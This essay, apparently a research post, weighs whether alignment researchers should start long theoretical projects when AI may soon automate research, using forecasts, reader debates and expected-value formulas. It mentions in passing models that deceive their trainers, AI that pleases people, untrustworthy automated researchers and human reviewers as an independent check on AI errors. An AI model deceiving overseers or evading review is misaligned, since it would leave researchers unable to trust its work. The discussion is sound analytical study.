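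Since people's conceptual work is hard to check too, the difficulty favours human researchers only if they make fewer errors than AI, or make errors that reviewers catch more often. Write $e$ for the share of results that are flawed and $d$ for the share of flaws that reviewers detect. If reviewers reject every result in which they find a flaw, the flawed share of what they accept is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}.$$

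Even if AI results are flawed less often than human results, the human results that pass review could be slightly more reliable, because reviewers may miss more of the AI's flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of human results are flawed and reviewers catch half of the flawed ones. About 5.3% of the accepted human results are then wrong. If 8% of AI results are flawed but reviewers catch only a quarter of those, about 6.1% of the accepted AI results are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured either the flaw rate or the catch rate for conceptual research in alignment.

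The five reasons Bowkis and colleagues give are about $d$, and they don't all favour human researchers equally. People also learn to write what reviewers and funders like, though less intensively than a model in training. Reviewers may find unfamiliar errors hard to spot at first, but they can learn to look for file names that give a test away. They may never notice a mistake they would have made themselves. The volume of AI research is a reason to ask for less of it. And if aligning a superintelligence needs arguments that no human can follow, human researchers won't produce them either.

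The remaining consideration is whether reviewers make the same errors, which is a good reason to keep people involved even if their judgement is worse. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the flaws in a set of safety arguments. Adding a second copy with the same blind spots would still leave 10% undetected. Adding a human reviewer who misses 40% would leave only 4%, if her errors are independent of the AI's. She would lose most of this advantage if she formed her opinions by reading the AI's summaries. A different company's model might also do the same job more cheaply, if its errors are independent enough.

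Direct evidence on whether humans or AI agents have better judgement is mixed. Human experts rejected the agents' work in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, and expert direction helped when an agent had to build a benchmark. But human ideas added little once researchers had chosen how to measure success, and none of these experiments tested philosophy or agent foundations. Many people believe that humans judge better in those fields, but their evidence is largely the opinion of human judges.

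A blind comparison would help. In the second round of First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing which system wrote which. They judged correctness, novelty and clarity, and at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. Alignment researchers could give referees an unlabeled mix of human and AI arguments. This would show whose arguments the referees prefer, but on hard-to-supervise tasks they may not prefer the better ones.

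A better test would use questions that later work settles. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent to be in a model's training data, and comparing how agents and people continue it. Alignment has some suitable cases, such as the early arguments about models that deceive their trainers, which experiments have since tested. If people working from those arguments predicted the results better than AI did, that would be evidence that people have an advantage in conceptual work. The interpretability researcher would have much less reason to expect her judgement to stay scarce if AI predicted the results better.

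## Whether long theoretical projects can pay off in time

If a theorist starts one of Soares's 25-year projects today and AI takes over alignment research in three years, she will have finished 12% of the project. A theory that incomplete seems unlikely to make anything safer. A researcher who expects capable AI soon could therefore accept that alignment needs decades of serial work and still see no point in starting.

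Whether she is right depends on how soon AI takes over and on what happens to the unfinished 12%.

### What the forecasts date

Current forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, gives some of the earliest dates. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

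OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but may miss that target. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that a system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

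At the other end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of this year's evidence appeared.

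Our theorist cares about the point at which AI does agent foundations so well that her own work adds little, and none of these milestones quite matches it. A superhuman AI researcher might be excellent at improving models and still choose poor definitions of "agent". AI could also well master alignment theory before it outperforms most professionals in every occupation.

The forecasts also change a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher later went from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's November review of Anthropic. A researcher who followed these forecasts might have taken up theory in 2025 and dropped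 it in 2026, before she had finished learning the field.

Other observers revised their timelines less in response to much the same evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work at OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than benchmarks do. He found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than a well-known scenario for 2027 had predicted. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR had studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

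Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project has made this assumption in all its forecasts since August, so they show how soon AI could reach each milestone if companies go as fast as they can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A long pause would give slow theoretical work its best chance of being useful, so a theorist should include the possibility of one when she estimates how many years she has.

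### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that theory can pay off even if people don't have time to finish it. Once AI can do alignment research, people will have to decide what it should work on, and the easiest direction to choose is one that somebody has already described. They could give the AI even a very incomplete agenda to continue. Without an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

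If a company with no theory of agents tells a thousand AI researchers to solve alignment, they will probably start with topics that already have many papers and benchmarks. But if a theorist has spent three years finding out why four definitions of "agent" fail and what a fifth would have to do, the company can assign fifty of the AI researchers to look for the fifth.

Nesov argues that, even without giving much weight to long timelines, it can be reasonable to prioritize work that people alone couldn't make practical for decades, because any progress made before AI takes over the research improves the instructions it will be given. He has agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Interpretability and the safeguards tested in control evaluations are more likely to be useful in the near term, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

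People still choose most of what AI researchers work on. At OpenAI, agents took on more work across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that they rarely did high-level planning. If that is still true when agents become good at theory, a person who has described a promising direction could have a lot of influence.

In mathematics, AI has already completed work that people started. The Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Balaban developed in the 1980s. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann left his successors a one-sentence statement precise enough for anyone to know what would count as a proof. Someone who has spent three years on "what is an agent?" may have nothing so definite to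 leave.

Alignment has at least one partial example. People posed the weak-to-strong problem and published several methods for it, and in April Wen and colleagues' agents took that work much further. However, those agents had a score to optimize, and they did best with their own methods. Anthropic's August follow-up is slightly more informative about Nesov's claim because its agents seemed to gain more from a survey of earlier research than from a human expert's new idea, though the evidence for the survey's effect comes from a single run.

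A direct test would be to give one group of agents a half-finished theory and another group only the original question. Experts could then compare the results without knowing which group produced them. Theory would still be hard to judge, but the experts could at least see whether the first group avoided mistakes the human theorist had already found.

### Who decides what the AI works on

Replying to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to choose to use the unfinished agenda. If an AI company's leaders don't respect it, their AI workforce is unlikely to pursue it unless the AIs see its value and either persuade the leaders or are free to choose their own projects. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should put a lot of effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, because otherwise all the work would likely be for nothing.

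Jurkovic also argued that there may be a period when AI is very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. Theorists with recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be more likely to get these jobs. Jurkovic also advised theorists to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy, but noted that this can conflict with building good relations, because working software may be what convinces a company that a theory is worth pursuing.

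John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company had a lasting technical lead, and that models close to the best would be publicly available as long as one leading company kept selling them. Theorists could then assign their agendas to automated researchers themselves, just as people already use the best public models for their own projects. On this view, theorists should worry less about persuading company leaders and more about learning to use automated researchers well.

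Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies do have a lead in computing power. He expected that once AI could do research, they would devote much more of that power to their own projects, leaving outside researchers unable to compete. He also thought relative speed mattered most, because finishing a theory of alignment sooner doesn't help if somebody builds a catastrophic AI first, so in his view theorists would still have to convince the companies.

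Wentworth doubted that the companies would all keep their AI to themselves. Building models and using them take different skills, so it makes sense for some firms to build them and others to pay to use them. He also doubted that a lack of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

Thane Ruthenis could imagine every leading company restricting access to its best models at about the same time. A model might become so useful for cyberattacks that selling it would bring lawsuits and political pressure, or so good at running a business that its developer would earn more by starting businesses with it than by renting it out. Less drastically, companies might sell their best models only to large, wealthy customers with verified identities. He said a 90-day lead matters much more when progress is fast, because it could become as large as the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He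 hoped that an organization friendly to safety research would arrange early access and share it with a range of trusted alignment researchers.

### Access to AI labour in 2026

So far, events have partly supported both sides. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, so Wentworth's condition that one leading company should keep selling its models still holds. But according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity help, and anyone who wants broader access has to pass an additional security review. These restrictions are close to what Ruthenis predicted, though they shouldn't hinder theorists much, because theoretical work rarely requires help with cyberattacks.

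The delay before release could hurt her more. The Indian Express reports that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came from internal models the company hadn't released. Employees who used the most capable one thought it made them about 12 times as productive, around double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These informal self-reports may well be too high. Inc. Russia reports that the AI Security Institute (2026) raised a similar concern in a letter to Britain's prime minister in late November, warning that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

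Suppose the public gets each model six months after its developer does. If AI learns to do good alignment theory 18 months before anyone builds a system that needs the theory, company staff have 18 months to use that AI and an outside theorist has 12. Losing a third of the time may be tolerable. But if AI learns to do the theory only six months before it is needed, the outside theorist has no time to use it. Wentworth could reasonably ignore the release delay when progress is slow, but it could be decisive if Lifland and colleagues are right.

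Outsiders also can't easily copy how company staff use their models. Anthropic redacted METR's findings about what exactly is driving the speed-up. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the redaction was partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details might show others how to go faster. That may be sensible, but it makes it harder for independent researchers to build the skills Wentworth recommended.

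Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their AI with thousands of times more computing power than outsiders do. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents was using over $600 of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Over 250 working days, an outsider would pay about $150,000 to match the median researcher and $1.75 million to match the one at the 90th percentile.

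A theorist may not need nearly that much. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer roughly estimate that the results in OpenAI's October manuscripts cost up to about $1,000 each. Even at that price, a new theorem every week would cost $52,000 a year. Wentworth seems right that computing power won't be the main obstacle for one person working on theory, at least while each theorem costs this little. Teixeira's argument is stronger for a programme that needs thousands of AI researchers or large training runs.

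But access only determines who can do the research. If the theorist uses a public model to finish her theory in 2028, and it shows that a company's training method is unsafe, the company still has to believe her and change the method. So Jurkovic's point about credibility applies even if Wentworth is right about access, although a finished theory should be easier to defend than an agenda.

### What an unfinished theory is worth

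Charbel-Raphaël, another reader of Nesov's post, accepted that future AI would probably get some benefit from an incomplete paper on decision theory, but he asked how large the benefit would be and what people would give up to provide it. He thought short timelines probably cut the usefulness of long theoretical research by a factor of ten. Time spent on it also can't be spent on experiments with current systems or on government policy.

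We can make this more precise. Suppose a theory takes eight years, and let $p$ be the chance that AI doesn't take over the research before then. Let a finished theory be worth 1 and an unfinished one $s$. The expected value of starting is

$$V = p + (1-p)\,s.$$

If $p$ is 30%, then $V = 0.3 + 0.7s$. With Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten, $s$ is 0.1 and the project is worth 0.37. If an unfinished theory keeps half its value, $s$ is 0.5 and the project is worth 0.65. If the researcher could instead spend the time on an immediate project worth 0.5, the theory is the better choice only if $s$ is above about 0.29.

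| Chance of having eight years | Value if $s$ = 0.1 | Value if $s$ = 0.3 | Value if $s$ = 0.5 | $s$ needed to beat 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | any |

Someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues might use the 10% row, mostly to allow for a pause. Taken literally, the Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would make theory worth starting even if an unfinished theory were useless. But AI could take over this kind of theory well before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, so the chance that human theorists have until 2050 is probably below 60%.

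The table also shows that Nesov is right that a person can believe in very short timelines and still favour theory. Even if the theorist has no chance of finishing, the required $s$ rises only to 0.5. But the person does have to believe that an unfinished theory keeps at least half its value.

That is a lot to ask, because several things have to go right before AI can make good use of her work. Somebody has to give the AI her agenda, which is Jurkovic's condition. The AI has to do the research honestly and well enough for people to rely on it. And her contribution has to improve the result, since the AI might have found the same ideas without her. Call the chances of the first two $a$ and $t$, and let $g$ be the share of the theory's final value that depends on her head start. Then

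$$s = a \times t \times g.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.5, $t$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.5. Then $s$ is 0.15, about half of the 0.29 she needs when $p$ is 30%. To reach 0.29 with the same $a$ and $t$, nearly all of the theory's value would have to depend on her head start. It is hard to get a high $s$ without being confident about all three.

One reader of Nesov's post wondered whether some ideas are so ambitious that only a superintelligence could complete them, in which case a few years of human progress would hardly matter. Another thought the plan works only if the approaches that are promising for people are also promising for AI. The harshest critic said that the AI people want help from will itself be misaligned and untrustworthy. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

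If $t$ is low, someone who makes automated research more reliable helps every unfinished agenda at once. Suppose there are twenty of them, all with the figures above. Raising $t$ from 0.60 to 0.63 adds 0.0075 to the value of each, or 0.15 in total, which equals the whole value of one theorist's unfinished work. But one person might not manage even that small an increase, and there have to be some agendas for the AI to work on.

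An unfinished theory could also do harm. Charbel-Raphaël asked how confident anyone is that current work in agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, handing it to AI might entrench bad ideas. A 10% chance that AI follows the theory in the wrong direction and loses work worth 0.5 would lower $s$ by 0.05, from 0.15 to 0.10. The result happens to match the tenfold loss he guessed. The danger is probably smaller if the theorist has clearly recorded her doubts, and larger if an AI trained to please people treats her agenda as the answer they want.

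Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have invested in long theoretical projects would welcome an argument that those projects still matter. That is a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but their motives don't change what an unfinished theory is worth. People who build automated researchers also have an interest in believing that automation will work.

The comparison depends just as much on the value of the other project. An interpretability researcher who stays in her field may be running experiments that agents could repeat next year in a few weeks. If getting those results a year earlier is worth only 0.2, she should prefer theory at $p$ = 30%, even if an unfinished theory is worth nothing. If she could instead build a test to identify which automated results are sound, staying in interpretability might be worth much more than 0.5.

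David Manheim defended long projects for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence could take a long time to arrive even if a weaker form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the weaker system doesn't necessarily solve the problem for the stronger one. A calculation by Clark, quoted in The Decoder, shows how that could happen. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each AI builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. A method that seems adequate for the first automated researcher may therefore not be enough for its distant successors, and aligning them would take a better theory. But AI may be doing most of the work on that theory by then, so Manheim's argument supports wanting the theory more than it supports having a person spend eight years on it now.

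### Whether to plan for the short timelines

Postponing a serial project delays its completion by the same amount. An eight-year theory that starts in 2030 instead of 2027 finishes in 2038 instead of 2035. Some people reason that urgent work has to happen now if AI is coming soon, and that there will be time for slow work later if it isn't. This is good advice for work that people can postpone and then speed up by hiring, but worse advice for serial projects.

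*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, compares how much good a person's effort would do if AI research and development became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is. For efforts to prevent AI from seizing power, Forethought multiplies how much they reduce the risk by how valuable the future would be if AI doesn't seize power.

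Work can reduce risk more if timelines are short, because the risk is higher and fewer people have time to address it. But Forethought estimates that the future is worth more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, by 29% in one estimate and 54% in the other. A sudden transition makes it more likely that a few people end up with extreme power, while a very late one gives authoritarian governments more influence.

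We can put this into the earlier calculation. Let $w$ be the value of the future if the theorist gets her eight years, compared with its value if she doesn't. For $p$ = 30%, the theory is as good as the immediate project when

$$0.3w + 0.7s = 0.5\,(0.3w + 0.7).$$

With $w$ = 1, this gives the earlier result of 0.29. With Forethought's two estimates, the required $s$ falls to 0.22 and 0.17. That noticeably strengthens the case for theory, though 0.17 is still above the 0.15 in the example.

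Forethought nonetheless finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start direct work immediately should focus on shorter timelines, because they can reduce the risk there by enough to outweigh the difference in value. It thinks funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, which would give them time to use their money well. The interpretability researcher is probably in the first group if she builds tests for automated research. She isn't if she spends the first year learning agent foundations, because a 2027 deadline would arrive before she had contributed much.

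Forethought calls the note rough and says the estimates could easily have come out the other way on a different day, so they are too uncertain to settle a close decision. But they do show that someone who thinks short timelines are more likely doesn't have to ignore longer ones.

### Writing for a reader who may be an AI

A theorist who may lose her job to AI in any given year should first write down the question she wants to answer, the approaches that failed, and a way to recognise a good answer. Normally she might spend several years building mathematical tools before finding out exactly which question they answer. If AI takes over her work in year three, it can probably rebuild the tools quickly, but it may lack her reasons for wanting them.

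Two replies to Nesov point in this direction. One reader thought that if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to produce are a framework for verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work. Charbel-Raphaël, though sceptical of the whole plan, suggested that people might give future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. Both suggestions would make the AI's work easier to check, which raises $t$ in the formula as well as $g$.

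This order also works better when forecasts are uncertain. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need AI to arrive after 2027 and plans that have no fallback if it does. If the theorist updates a clear statement of her problem every few months, she has something to hand over in 2027, and she can keep going if nobody needs it yet.

However, she may not be able to write such a statement. Soares thinks finding the right concepts is much of what makes alignment slow, so the question might not become clear until year fifteen. In that case, after three years she would have some failed definitions and a sense of why they failed. An AI could use those to avoid repeating her mistakes, but it would still have to do the slowest part of the project.
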